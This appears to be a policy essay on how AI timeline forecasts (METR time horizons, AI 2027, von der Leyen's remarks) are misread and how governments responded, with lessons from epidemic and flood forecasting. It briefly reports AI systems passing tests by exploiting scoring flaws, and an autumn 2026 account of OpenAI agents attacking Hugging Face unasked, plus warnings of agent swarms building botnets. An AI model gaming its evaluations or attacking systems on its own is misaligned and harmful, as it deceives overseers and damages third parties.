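In November 2025 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, meaning that it would fail about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. People often shorten such a result to "AI can now do five hours of work", which suggests that it can reliably finish an afternoon's job. METR put its horizon at 80% success at only 27 minutes. A logistic curve through these two estimates gives the system a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task, and a 90% chance only when the task takes a person about seven minutes or less.

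Newer systems have passed three hours at 80% success. But an official can't judge how useful or dangerous a system is from a single number, because that depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose a benefits office needs ten one-hour tasks done correctly in a row, and the system has a 71% chance at each. If the failures are independent, it will complete all ten only about 3% of the time, so the 50% horizon exaggerates what it can do for the office. A hacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. A system that succeeds half the time will do so within five attempts 97% of the time, again if the failures are independent, so the 50% horizon understates what it can do for the hacker.

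METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, or about three and a half doublings. METR first estimated, in March 2025, that horizons had been doubling every seven months, and at that rate the interval covered about two years of progress. METR said that the upper end probably didn't reflect the system's real ability, but that its tests contained too few long tasks to rule it out. The trend is better established than the estimate for any one system, because errors in the tasks tend to affect all the systems in the same way.

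METR also has to decide what counts as a success. AI systems sometimes pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rather than doing the task. Claude Opus 4.5's curve is so flat that accepting a few doubtful solutions makes a large difference to its time horizon. If accepting them raised success on tasks of 4 hours and 49 minutes from 50% to 60%, and the curve's slope, b, stayed the same, the horizon would double to more than nine and a half hours.

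In January 2026 METR published a note on how people misunderstand the measure. The horizon is how long a task would take a person, not how long an AI system can work alone. The system usually finishes much faster. The horizon also does not apply to all kinds of work. In an earlier comparison, METR found that horizons for tasks such as navigating a website by sight were dozens of times shorter than those for software.

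METR specified the 50% success rate and the kinds of task from the beginning. But it also announced its result without them, saying that the length of tasks AI can do was doubling every seven months. Most people who repeated that sentence had no reason to suspect that "can do" meant "succeeds at half the time".

### The year in the title

AI 2027, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, is a story with forecasts attached. Its readers included JD Vance, the US vice-president. The story describes, month by month, how AI systems might take over programming early in 2027, then AI research, and become far more capable than people by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, the AI systems wipe out humanity.

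Many people took the title as a prediction that this would happen in 2027. By the time the story appeared, Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was 2028, and that of his co-author Eli Lifland was in the early 2030s. The group had chosen 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year. That is compatible with a later median, as a made-up forecast shows:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
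|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 14% | 37% |
| 2029 | 11% | 48% |
| 2030 | 9% | 57% |

AGI is most likely to arrive in 2027, but the chance of that is only 18%, and the median is 2030. The chance that events follow the whole story is below 18%, because every other detail has to come true as well.

The group explained the difference in notes to the story, but few people read them, and everyone who mentions the story repeats its title. Kokotajlo and his colleagues therefore bear much of the responsibility for this misreading. A title without a year would have been more accurate, though it would probably have attracted less attention.

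The story came with a model that estimated when AI would be able to do the work of the best programmers. One version extended METR's trend until the time horizon reached a length that the group thought sufficient. It gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, the time needed for n doublings is then:

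T = 10d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

T never exceeds 10d, however large n becomes. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months.

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model. He argued that the group had given little justification for this curve, that it fitted past data poorly, and that it largely determined the answer. For example, suppose AI needs a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours. The formula gives 28 months if the starting horizon is 15 minutes and 39 months if it is one second. Making the starting horizon 900 times shorter adds only 11 months, so measuring today's systems more carefully would hardly change the forecast. With a constant doubling time, the same two starting points would give 42 and 86 months.

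Titotal also found differences between the model's code and its published description, and complained that a graph the group had shared did not show the model's actual output. Lifland conceded several errors and revised the model and the group's description of it, but he defended the idea of an accelerating trend. He argued that if AI eventually becomes better than people at tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite at some point, which can't happen if the doubling time stays constant. This is a reasonable argument that the trend will eventually bend upwards, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10% is the right amount.

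Lifland also said that the group based its forecasts on judgement as well as on the model. The errors therefore damage the forecasts less, but the simulations were also weaker evidence for the forecasts than the mathematics made them seem.

The group's later revisions were also misread. After its new model of December 2025 gave later dates, newspapers, including the Guardian, reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his date for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The group replied that such reports contained substantial errors. His median date for AGI had moved from 2028 to about 2030, but journalists who compared the new dates with the year in the title were using a year he had never given as his median.

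In early 2026 the group graded the story's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about two-thirds as fast as predicted. At that pace, events the story placed at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication, would take 48 months and arrive in spring 2029. The group was grading its own work, but it had published the predictions beforehand and the result was unflattering. It later moved its dates earlier again. Some of the group's dates are for full automation of coding and others are for AGI or a superhuman AI researcher, so anyone who treats them all as AGI dates will mistake some differences between milestones for changes in the forecast.

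### "Already next year"

At a conference on the EU budget on 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, said that during negotiations over the current budget "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

Ursula von der Leyen gave no source for her comments on superintelligence. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the European Commission for one under freedom-of-information rules. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that the Commission eventually supplied statements by the heads of three American technology companies: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

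Amodei's best-known statement was more cautious than hers. In October 2024 he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. If the Commission relied on remarks like this one, someone there treated the early end of a range as the expected date.

On 10 November 2025 the council published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the claim. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported 73 signatories. A week later Shrishak and Birhane (2025), who had both backed the letter, put the number at more than 200 in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*. The letter, partly reproduced in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), called the executives' words "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" and objected that the Commission had repeated them without independent scientific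 verification.

The objection about verification is the stronger of the two. The executives could be right despite their obvious interest in what they predicted, and Todd's comparison gives some reason to take such people's short-range predictions seriously. But the Commission could have consulted surveys, forecasting platforms and its own scientists, and the sources it released suggest that it relied on three people who all sell AI or the chips it runs on. Her "we expect" hid this, because listeners would naturally take the prediction for the Commission's own assessment.

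A spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the next year. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* quotes the spokesperson as saying, "We are saying that progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested". Von der Leyen had indeed said "approach human reasoning" rather than "reach human level", but she had also given a date, which the spokesperson left out.

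The President of the European Commission said that AI would approach human reasoning, but others reported a stronger claim. Lifeboat Foundation used the headline *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026*. MLex wrote that she had claimed AI would "reach" human-level reasoning. Combs described her remark as a statement about superintelligence, or AI that surpasses people, which she hadn't mentioned in the sentence at issue. Even people who criticised the claim, or reported the criticism, disagreed about what it was.

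Her wording made this hard to avoid. "Approach human reasoning" has no agreed meaning, so nobody can score the forecast now that 2026 has come. AI seems to have solved a famous open problem in mathematics in September, and someone could reasonably say that this more than approaches human reasoning, while someone else could point to the ordinary office work that AI still gets wrong. Part of the apparent 24-year jump, from 2050 to 2026, may also have come from a change of milestone. Forecasts made around 2020 that gave dates near 2050 generally concerned AI that could match people across most work, which is a much higher standard than approaching human reasoning.

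Her argument didn't need the date. She went on to say that it was impossible to know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period, and concluded that the budget must be able to respond fast. Uncertainty is a good argument for a flexible budget, but a confident forecast for 2026 would, if anything, have supported deciding in advance how to spend the money.

### Four kinds of error

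The changes of meaning in these cases fall into four groups. A lost condition is an assumption or restriction that someone leaves out. A lost interval is a range that someone reduces to a single number. A changed definition keeps the number but changes what it refers to. Borrowed authority makes a claim seem to come from more people, or from better-informed or more independent people, than it does.

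| Error | Where it happened |
|---|---|
| Lost condition | "Succeeds half the time, mostly on software" became "can do". A possible course of events became a prediction for 2027. |
| Lost interval | A range from under two hours to over 20 became "nearly five hours". A spread of many years became the year in a title. |
| Changed definition | Extinction or disempowerment became extinction. Approaching human reasoning became human-level AI, then superintelligence. |
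| Borrowed authority | 162 conference authors became half of all AI researchers. Three executives' statements became what the Commission expected. |

Most of the misread epidemic forecasts would fall into the same groups. The October 2020 slide left out a condition, and Mathews invoked the authority of experts who had privately thought a pandemic unlikely. But a changed definition is much easier to miss with AI. People know what deaths and hospital admissions are, so a journalist who confused the two would soon be corrected. Few people would notice if a date for automated programming were reported as a date for AGI.

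An official can find most lost conditions, lost intervals and changed definitions by reading the original. In all but the last of these cases, the original was free to read online. Borrowed authority can be harder to detect. Von der Leyen's sentence did not show where the date had come from, and it took a freedom-of-information request to find out.

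## What have governments done with AI forecasts?

Politicians now mention AI forecasts in speeches, interviews and bills, but it is hard to show that a forecast changed what a government did, because we seldom know what officials planned before they saw it. We can still check whether they held the same position before the forecast existed, and whether they changed it when the forecast changed. In the United States, where most of the known cases come from, these checks suggest that forecasts have had very little effect on government decisions.

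### A Manhattan Project without a date

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. Such a programme makes sense only if AGI is fairly near. The original Manhattan Project built a bomb in about three years, and a similar programme would waste most of its money if AGI depends on discoveries 30 years away.

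But the recommendation gave neither a date nor a probability for AGI. Nobody can tell how distant AGI would have to be for the commission to change its mind, so a forecast was at most an unstated premise. A simpler explanation for why the commission saw AGI as a race is that Congress created it to watch China. The commission could recommend the programme but had no power to start it.

Vice-President JD Vance is among the most senior officials known to have read a detailed AI timeline. According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report that draws on the Guardian, he appeared to refer to AI 2027 in a May 2025 interview while discussing an arms race with China. Ross Douthat of the New York Times, who was interviewing him, asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know,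 because China might not pause. In the AI 2027 ending where humanity dies, the same fear leads the United States to continue rather than pause.

The interview shows that Vance paid attention to the story, but not that it changed his policy. He had already argued against heavy AI regulation in a speech in Paris in February 2025, two months before AI 2027 came out.

### When progress seemed slow

In August 2025, just after OpenAI released a model that disappointed many people, David Sacks wrote that the "doomer" predictions had been wrong. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was then the White House's adviser on AI. He said the predictions had assumed that one company's AI would improve itself and leave the rest behind, but the leading models were performing about equally well.

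Sacks had a point about the companies. More than a year later, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still thought that leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But companies can be close together and still all be advancing quickly, and most forecasters underestimated AI's progress on tests over the following year.

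His opposition to regulation didn't depend on the pace of AI progress. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account, quotes him over 15 months. In May 2025 he called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about" but said there was no evidence for the level of alarm. In October he accused Anthropic of a strategy of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules that would protect it from competitors. In August 2026, when AI was advancing much faster, he attacked a proposal to test models before release as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences.

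Someone can consistently oppose such rules whether AI progress is fast or slow. Sacks argued in 2026 that the queue would let China win, and that concern becomes more pressing if AGI is near. But if he would have opposed the rules either way, then he didn't base his position on the slow progress of 2025, even though he used it as an argument.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions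 of dollars in damage.

This warning is more useful than a date for AGI because it specifies a capability, a period and a kind of harm. But Amodei gave no probability. A swarm that "could" do this might also never try, so researchers would have to test the capability in a simulation to find out whether he was right.

He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic countries limit the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying their misbehaviour.

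Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* on 23 September that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Within days, however, Trump and the heads of leading companies signed a voluntary accord on what he calls "super intelligence". The White House also agreed with China to set up a hotline for AI incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the hotline and wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to his outside evaluators.

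In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would also sit on it, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the force would consult AI companies, public interest groups, religious organisations and others.

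In November the Justice Department set up a task force of its own. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's job as protecting American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. Amodei's essay describes a different danger, in which the AI agents themselves are out of control.

The warnings may have hastened the accord, but they came soon after the attack on Hugging Face. As with the American response to Ebola, the forecast and the emergency came so close together that we can't tell from the timing which one prompted the government to act. The hotline and the outside evaluators would both help governments learn about incidents, which suggests that the emergency mattered at least as much as the warnings. Amodei's main request was to limit the pace of progress, and nothing in the White House's response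 did so.

### Congress and the voters

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further than Amodei. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass Congress, which Republicans then controlled.

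In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders called AI a national emergency. Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, quotes his claim that the technology's creators see "a significant chance of eliminating our species". Some do, including Geoffrey Hinton, but others put the risk near zero. The word "significant" is also as vague as the "strong possibility" in the swine flu memo of 1976.

Here a forecast is at least part of the stated reason for a policy. It is unclear how much the forecast influenced the policy, because Sanders also warned about the economy and pointed out that opposing AI had been popular in the midterm elections. Voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*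 (2026). The poll asked about both subjects together, so a voter worried about electricity bills and one worried about extinction could have given the same answer.

The clearest sign that AI forecasts have influenced legislation may be a technical provision. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Her version of the bill would require companies to disclose how far AI is building new models with little human help, and to submit to audits of this work. This process, known as recursive self-improvement, drives events in AI 2027 and many other forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon. But companies had also begun to report early forms of it, so Trahan could have become interested in it without any forecast.

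Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that House Republicans hoped to pass a bill before Democrats took control of Congress in January. The bill would give $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 to a federal centre that tests AI and develops standards.

At the start of December, none of these bills had become law. If Amodei's worry was well founded, dangerous swarms could arrive between March and September 2027. He had written in June that Congress can take several years to act, so by his own forecast ordinary legislation would probably come too late.

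### Who gains from a forecast?

Amodei sells the technology he warns about, and a forecast that AI will soon be immensely powerful can attract customers and investors. Anthropic went public in November 2026. On 30 November he announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and he proposed new laws. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading to $98.85, after falling below their issue price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence of why investors bought, but they evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster.

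Regulation could also help Anthropic if smaller rivals find compliance harder to afford. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that rules aimed at firms with "armies of lawyers" would let those firms write the rules and keep others out. Phillips quotes OpenAI's leaders on a related interest, saying that shared standards would keep more cautious companies from losing ground to the rest.

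Some of these interests conflict. Six weeks is a substantial delay when competitors are only months apart, and a company that talks about catastrophe may provoke a ban. A forecast of short timelines, combined with moderate regulation, would best suit Anthropic's interests, and that is roughly what Amodei offers. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that Anthropic also released new versions of its leading models that same month, and that the company had repeatedly warned investors it would have to balance safety against commercial interests.

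The critics have interests as well. Start-up investors such as Sacks could lose money if rules are costly, so they gain if people think the danger is distant or exaggerated. Hinton left Google in 2023 and Daniel Kokotajlo, who led AI 2027, left OpenAI, so neither now works for a company that sells AI. But a non-profit forecasting group still needs donations and attention, and an alarming date is more likely to attract them than a dull one. The reputations of well-known sceptics depend on AI falling short.

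A minister can use forecasters' interests to decide which claims to check first, but not to determine which forecast is wrong. Company leaders did well in Benjamin Todd's comparison despite their interests.

### Do short timelines start races?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that many of those who warned about AGI helped to cause what they feared. He says their talk of imminent AGI gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that the technology was critical to the nation's survival. His main example is a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human control. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, rejected those terms and signed a contract with OpenAI instead. Marcus suggests that hype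 may partly explain why Hegseth was so aggressive.

Marcus offers no direct evidence of what Hegseth had read or believed. A defence secretary could want powerful software, and resent a supplier that restricts its use, without having any view on when AGI will arrive. The commission's 2024 proposal is a better example for Marcus, because it treated AGI as something a country must reach first.

Forecasts of AGI could plausibly become self-fulfilling by coordinating investment. Sarma and colleagues give the precedent of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The semiconductor industry used it as a shared plan, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because firms knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up.

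Marcus also says the short timelines were wrong, and in 2025 he wrote that timelines of two to three years "don't even pass the sniff test". His argument about races doesn't depend on this claim, because an accurate forecast can start a race just as easily as a false one. The race would be more dangerous if AGI really were close.

The main argument for forecasting AI timelines is that governments ignore a problem until it seems urgent. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, once argued that forecasting timelines wasn't the best use of people's time, since many good policies don't depend on when advanced AI arrives. He later changed his mind because he came to think that most policymakers won't act unless they see a situation as urgent, so somebody has to explain credibly why it is. He pointed to the many warnings about pandemics that governments had neglected before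 COVID-19.

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) describes a similar experience. Amodei writes that AI seemed like another consumer app to anyone who looked only at what it could do at the time, and that it was hard to persuade most policymakers to do more than leave it alone. He has a stake in the matter, but the sequence of events gives his account some support. Detailed warnings had circulated in the United States for years before the accord and the hotline, which followed within three months of a real attack. This suggests that governments do respond to urgency, but that incidents convince them of it more effectively than forecasts do.

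Marcus and Brundage could both be right, because urgency makes a government more likely to act but doesn't determine which action it takes. Suppose a programme to build AGI costs $100 billion and would raise a country's chance of being first by 20 percentage points, and ministers value being first at $5 trillion. By the cost-loss rule, the programme is worth its cost if the chance of AGI arriving in time is above 10%. Suppose also that AGI would cause an expected $2 trillion of harm, and that a $20 billion safety programme would prevent a tenth of it. The safety programme is also worth its cost if the chance is above 10%. A minister whose estimate of that chance rises from 5% to 30% therefore has a new reason to fund both.

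The two programmes differ in value only if racing makes the technology more dangerous. If racing adds more than $1 trillion to the expected harm, it is a bad investment however soon AGI arrives. An official who has read only a forecast of dates doesn't learn how much harm racing adds, and may rely on existing views about China, as Vance seems to have done.

Urgency that rests on a date can also disappear when the date moves. In January 2026, *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* in The Independent reported that the AI 2027 group now expected superintelligence in 2034. In November, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought it might arrive as soon as 2027. A government that followed these reports would have treated AI as less urgent in January and as an emergency in November, without enough time in between to finish any policy work.

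### Which policies depend on the date?

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments sort policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international discussion are useful whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. The case for strict safety requirements in the near term depends on AGI being close, while the case for a wait-and-see approach to jobs depends on it being further off. The table applies this idea to policies that Americans have proposed. The first three judgements follow Sarma and colleagues, and the others extend their reasoning.

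| Policy | How much does its value depend on the date? |
|---|---|
| A government centre for testing AI | Little. Its staff and methods would be useful in any case. |
| Support for AI research and training | Little, if the aim is to stay competitive. |
| Retraining and unemployment insurance | Partly. Payments can wait for job losses, but the systems take years to set up. |
| A permanent ban on superintelligence | Less than one might expect. It costs little until someone is able to build it. |
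| A pause on the most advanced AI | A great deal. It would delay useful products immediately. |
| A Manhattan Project for AGI | A great deal. It would waste money if AGI is decades away. |

The second row is the most debatable. Sarma and colleagues say that support for innovation should continue whatever one believes about timelines, because research programmes and computing centres take years to build. That follows if faster progress is good for the country. But the advice still depends on one's view of the risk, because someone who fears that AI will soon improve itself beyond human control would see public money for computing centres as part of the danger.

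Whether a ban would have few drawbacks also depends on its wording. The Sanders bill defines superintelligence partly as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and people could argue for years over whether an existing system already does.

Amodei's proposed speed limit is a rule that doesn't rely on a date. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new leading model for research on future models, except for safety work. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If each generation of models takes a year, and work on the next can't begin until the wait is over, a 90-day wait makes each generation take 25% longer and a 14-day wait 4% longer. If AI cuts the time for a generation to 60 days, the 90-day wait adds 150% and the 14-day wait adds 23%.

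The rule therefore has little effect while progress is slow and a large effect if it accelerates, and nobody has to predict which will happen. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the older model in the meantime. Casar objects that slowing down isn't enough for AI that people can't control. A waiting period indeed wouldn't stop a company from eventually building such a system.

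### Are the costs of a mistake unequal?

A common argument for assuming short timelines is that preparing too late would be much worse than preparing too early. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If governments prepare for that date and AGI arrives in 2050, they will have spent money early on expertise and testing, most of which they would have wanted anyway.

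Sarma and colleagues make this argument, then a good case against taking it too far. Rules written too early may favour large companies, restrict models that anyone can download, and hinder people who use AI for defence. They may also discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions never pursued. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread across many people and arrive late. Taken to an extreme, the argument could justify almost any spending on precautions, since someone can always point to a possible catastrophe.

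The argument is much stronger for testing centres than for a pause, because most of the money spent on a testing centre isn't wasted if AGI comes late, whereas a year of new medicines and better software lost to a pause can't be recovered. Sarma and colleagues therefore favour measures that work tolerably well across many possible futures. For security, however, they advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if it isn't for sale.

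### What should make a government think again?

A government can decide in advance what evidence would make it reconsider, rather than choose a date. Sarma and colleagues, for example, say people should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI either completes several-week software projects without help or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Both triggers would be hard to apply. METR was already short of long tasks in 2025, and these projects would take much longer. The second trigger depends on what counts as research. Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker, so the company could have passed the halfway point some time ago if writing code is the measure, yet be nowhere near it if the measure is choosing research questions. The companies also hold the data and have commercial reasons to prefer one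 answer or the other.

Sarma and colleagues themselves warn against treating such indicators as trip wires that set off a fixed response. They want triggers to start a reassessment and leave the decision open. AI has passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, but policy didn't change dramatically after any one of them. People disagree about what a result means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

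This is sensible, but it leaves a government free to reassess and change nothing, as officials did in their early reviews of the swine flu programme. A government could at least commit to publishing an explanation each time an indicator passes the agreed level, including when it decides not to act.

### A range without a central date

In the International AI Safety Report 2026, which over 100 experts helped to produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that between now and 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at recent rates, or accelerate dramatically. They write that shortages of data or energy could slow progress, and that AI could accelerate it by speeding up AI research. They avoid the question of when AGI will arrive and make no policy recommendations.

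This presentation gives politicians no single year to quote and can't be turned into a headline like "superintelligence in 2027". The report is similarly cautious about what AI can already do. It says AI agents can "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. That is close to METR's 80% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 and far below the more widely quoted 50% horizon.

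But the three paths come without probabilities, so a minister can't learn from them which is most likely. MPs complained about the same omission in the Omicron scenarios. The case for a pause is much stronger if dramatic acceleration is likely than if it is a remote possibility. Bengio and colleagues describe the underlying problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Without probabilities, governments can't easily judge which mistake is the greater danger.

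The causes they name are more useful than the range, because officials can look for them. In February the report treated AI that speeds up AI research as a condition for dramatic acceleration. By September Amodei was saying this had begun. A government can ask companies for the evidence, or have someone independent check it, without having a date for AGI.

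## Which practices make forecasts more useful to decision-makers?

Most proposals for making forecasts more useful change how people work with the model rather than the model itself. A randomised trial supports one of them, releasing aid when a flood forecast passes an agreed threshold, but the trial didn't test what happens when the forecast is wrong. The evidence for the others comes mainly from interviews and from people describing their own work.

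### Modellers and officials in the same team

For most of 2020, Britain's modellers had to guess what ministers were planning. A group based at Monash University in Melbourne tried to avoid this problem in three Asian countries. *COVID-19 collaborative modelling for policy response in the Philippines, Malaysia and Vietnam* (Hughes, Ragonnet and colleagues, 2022) describes how World Health Organization offices connected the modellers with health ministries and local researchers. The local teams explained which policies their governments were considering, such as reopening schools in Malaysia. They also supplied facts missing from the data, such as when people had stopped keeping their distance. Once both sides were satisfied with the results, the local teams took them to decision-makers.

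Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, modellers noticed an odd pattern in the deaths reported in the Philippines. Local surveillance staff explained that the disease was hard to classify as a cause of death and that reports were arriving late. Someone working from the data alone might have concluded that the disease itself had changed.

Each country also had its own modellers, who could explain the results and their assumptions to officials. Other governments seem to want this kind of help. *Informing the development of transmission modelling guidance* draws on 15 interviews with modellers and vaccination decision-makers. The decision-makers with little experience of modelling had low confidence in their ability to interpret it, and wanted training and continuing contact with "knowledge brokers".

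Hughes and colleagues say their models accurately predicted the timing and size of epidemic peaks, but they give no error figures. As signs of influence, they cite media releases in Vietnam and the Philippines that acknowledged the modelling. These acknowledgements don't show that the modelling changed a decision, and the team was assessing its own work.

The arrangement also required fast work. Many of the modellers had worked on tuberculosis, where a project can take several months, but officials now often wanted results within days, and a projection could be irrelevant within weeks. The modellers had too little time to explore how their choice of model structure affected the results, so the projections left out some of the structural uncertainty.

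Working closely with officials can also bias a model towards what they already believe. When results clashed with local intuition, Hughes and colleagues' teams looked for the reason and considered revising the model. This can catch real errors, but it can also introduce that bias. Modellers could guard against it by recording each revision and why they made it. The teams kept some distance by generally not recommending policies, because they had no economists or educators.

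### Tools designed with their users

The Scenario Modeling Hub, whose long-range COVID-19 projections were often overconfident, publishes its results on a website for American health officials. Chen, Dave and colleagues redesigned the website with help from its users, as they describe in *Design as an Ingredient* (2026). They held three rounds of online focus groups between January and July 2025. In the first, 19 officials explained what they needed projections for. In the second, 16 commented on the existing graphs and some sketches, and in the third, nine tried rough prototypes.

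The officials wanted local projections, clear information about data and methods, and a way to compare interventions. They preferred simple graphs with some context. The last group liked having the main findings written on the dashboard, and wanted optional learning materials instead of a compulsory introduction.

These are sensible requests, but some could make misreadings more likely. An epidemiologist who visits every week doesn't need the introduction, but a newcomer who is allowed to skip it may never learn that a scenario isn't a prediction. Officials will also tend to quote the written findings, so each finding needs to include the condition it depends on.

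The study, a preprint posted in August 2026, reports what officials liked. A better test would show some officials the old dashboard and others the new one, ask them all the same questions about a projection, and count the correct answers. Focus groups cost little compared with building a model, but the ones in this study took seven months, so designers would need to do most of this work between emergencies.

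### Agreeing in advance when to act

Aid agencies have traditionally paid for flood relief after the flood. Under forecast-based finance, they agree beforehand on a forecast threshold, what they will do when a forecast crosses it, and where the money will come from. The UN's World Food Programme began working this way in 2015 and reached 4.1 million people in 36 countries in 2023, according to its *Impact of Anticipatory Action for Floods in Nepal* (2025).

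*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UN used two forecast thresholds, set in advance, to trigger flood aid along Bangladesh's Jamuna River in July 2020. The first was a better than 50% chance, ten days ahead, that the river's flow would stay above 100,000 cubic metres a second for three days. The river reaches that flow about once in five years. When the forecast crossed this threshold on 4 July, the World Food Programme began phoning households to check that they were eligible for aid. The second threshold was a water level 0.85 metres above the government's danger level, forecast five days ahead. The forecast crossed it on 11 July, and this released the money.

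WFP sent 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks of food, to each of 23,434 households. Most of the money went out from 14 to 18 July, and on average it arrived seven days before the flood peaked locally. In the severe flood of 2019, cash from the same UN fund reached people 100 days after the peak.

Pople and colleagues compared households that received the 2020 payments with others on the same aid lists that had no working account with the mobile-money company WFP used. Three months after the payments, children in the households that received cash were 5% more likely to have eaten at least three meals the previous day, and adults reported 18.7% higher life satisfaction. The researchers couldn't check whether the two groups differed in other ways, such as income.

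Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) largely avoid that problem in *Fast Action for Floods* by running a randomised trial. They assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive cash either within days of a flood warning or at least a month after the flood peaked. Some Bangladeshi villages waited two months. Within each country, households received the same amount whether they were paid early or late.

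A few weeks after the flood, households paid early were 4.2 percentage points more likely to have an acceptable diet than those not yet paid. They also scored 6.8% lower on an index of coping strategies that people use when food is short, and had slightly fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression. The differences largely disappeared once everyone had received the money, so early payment helped people for a few weeks without leaving them worse off later.

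In Nepal the cash began to arrive two days after the flood peaked, so the Nepal half of the trial tested fast payment rather than payment before the peak. In Bangladesh the cash arrived two days before the peak. The paper gives both 18 June and 4 July as the date of the Bangladeshi trigger, so it is hard to tell how long WFP took to deliver cash after the forecast.

The trial also did not test the main risk of relying on forecasts. WFP had chosen the recipients in both groups before the flood, and the flood came. In other years an agency will pay for a flood that never arrives, or fail to pay for one the forecast missed. Thompson and Gibbins (2026) call this mismatch "basis risk". They argue that agencies should evaluate forecasts by their humanitarian results, and that people will trust a trigger only if it is also transparent, accountable and informed by local views.

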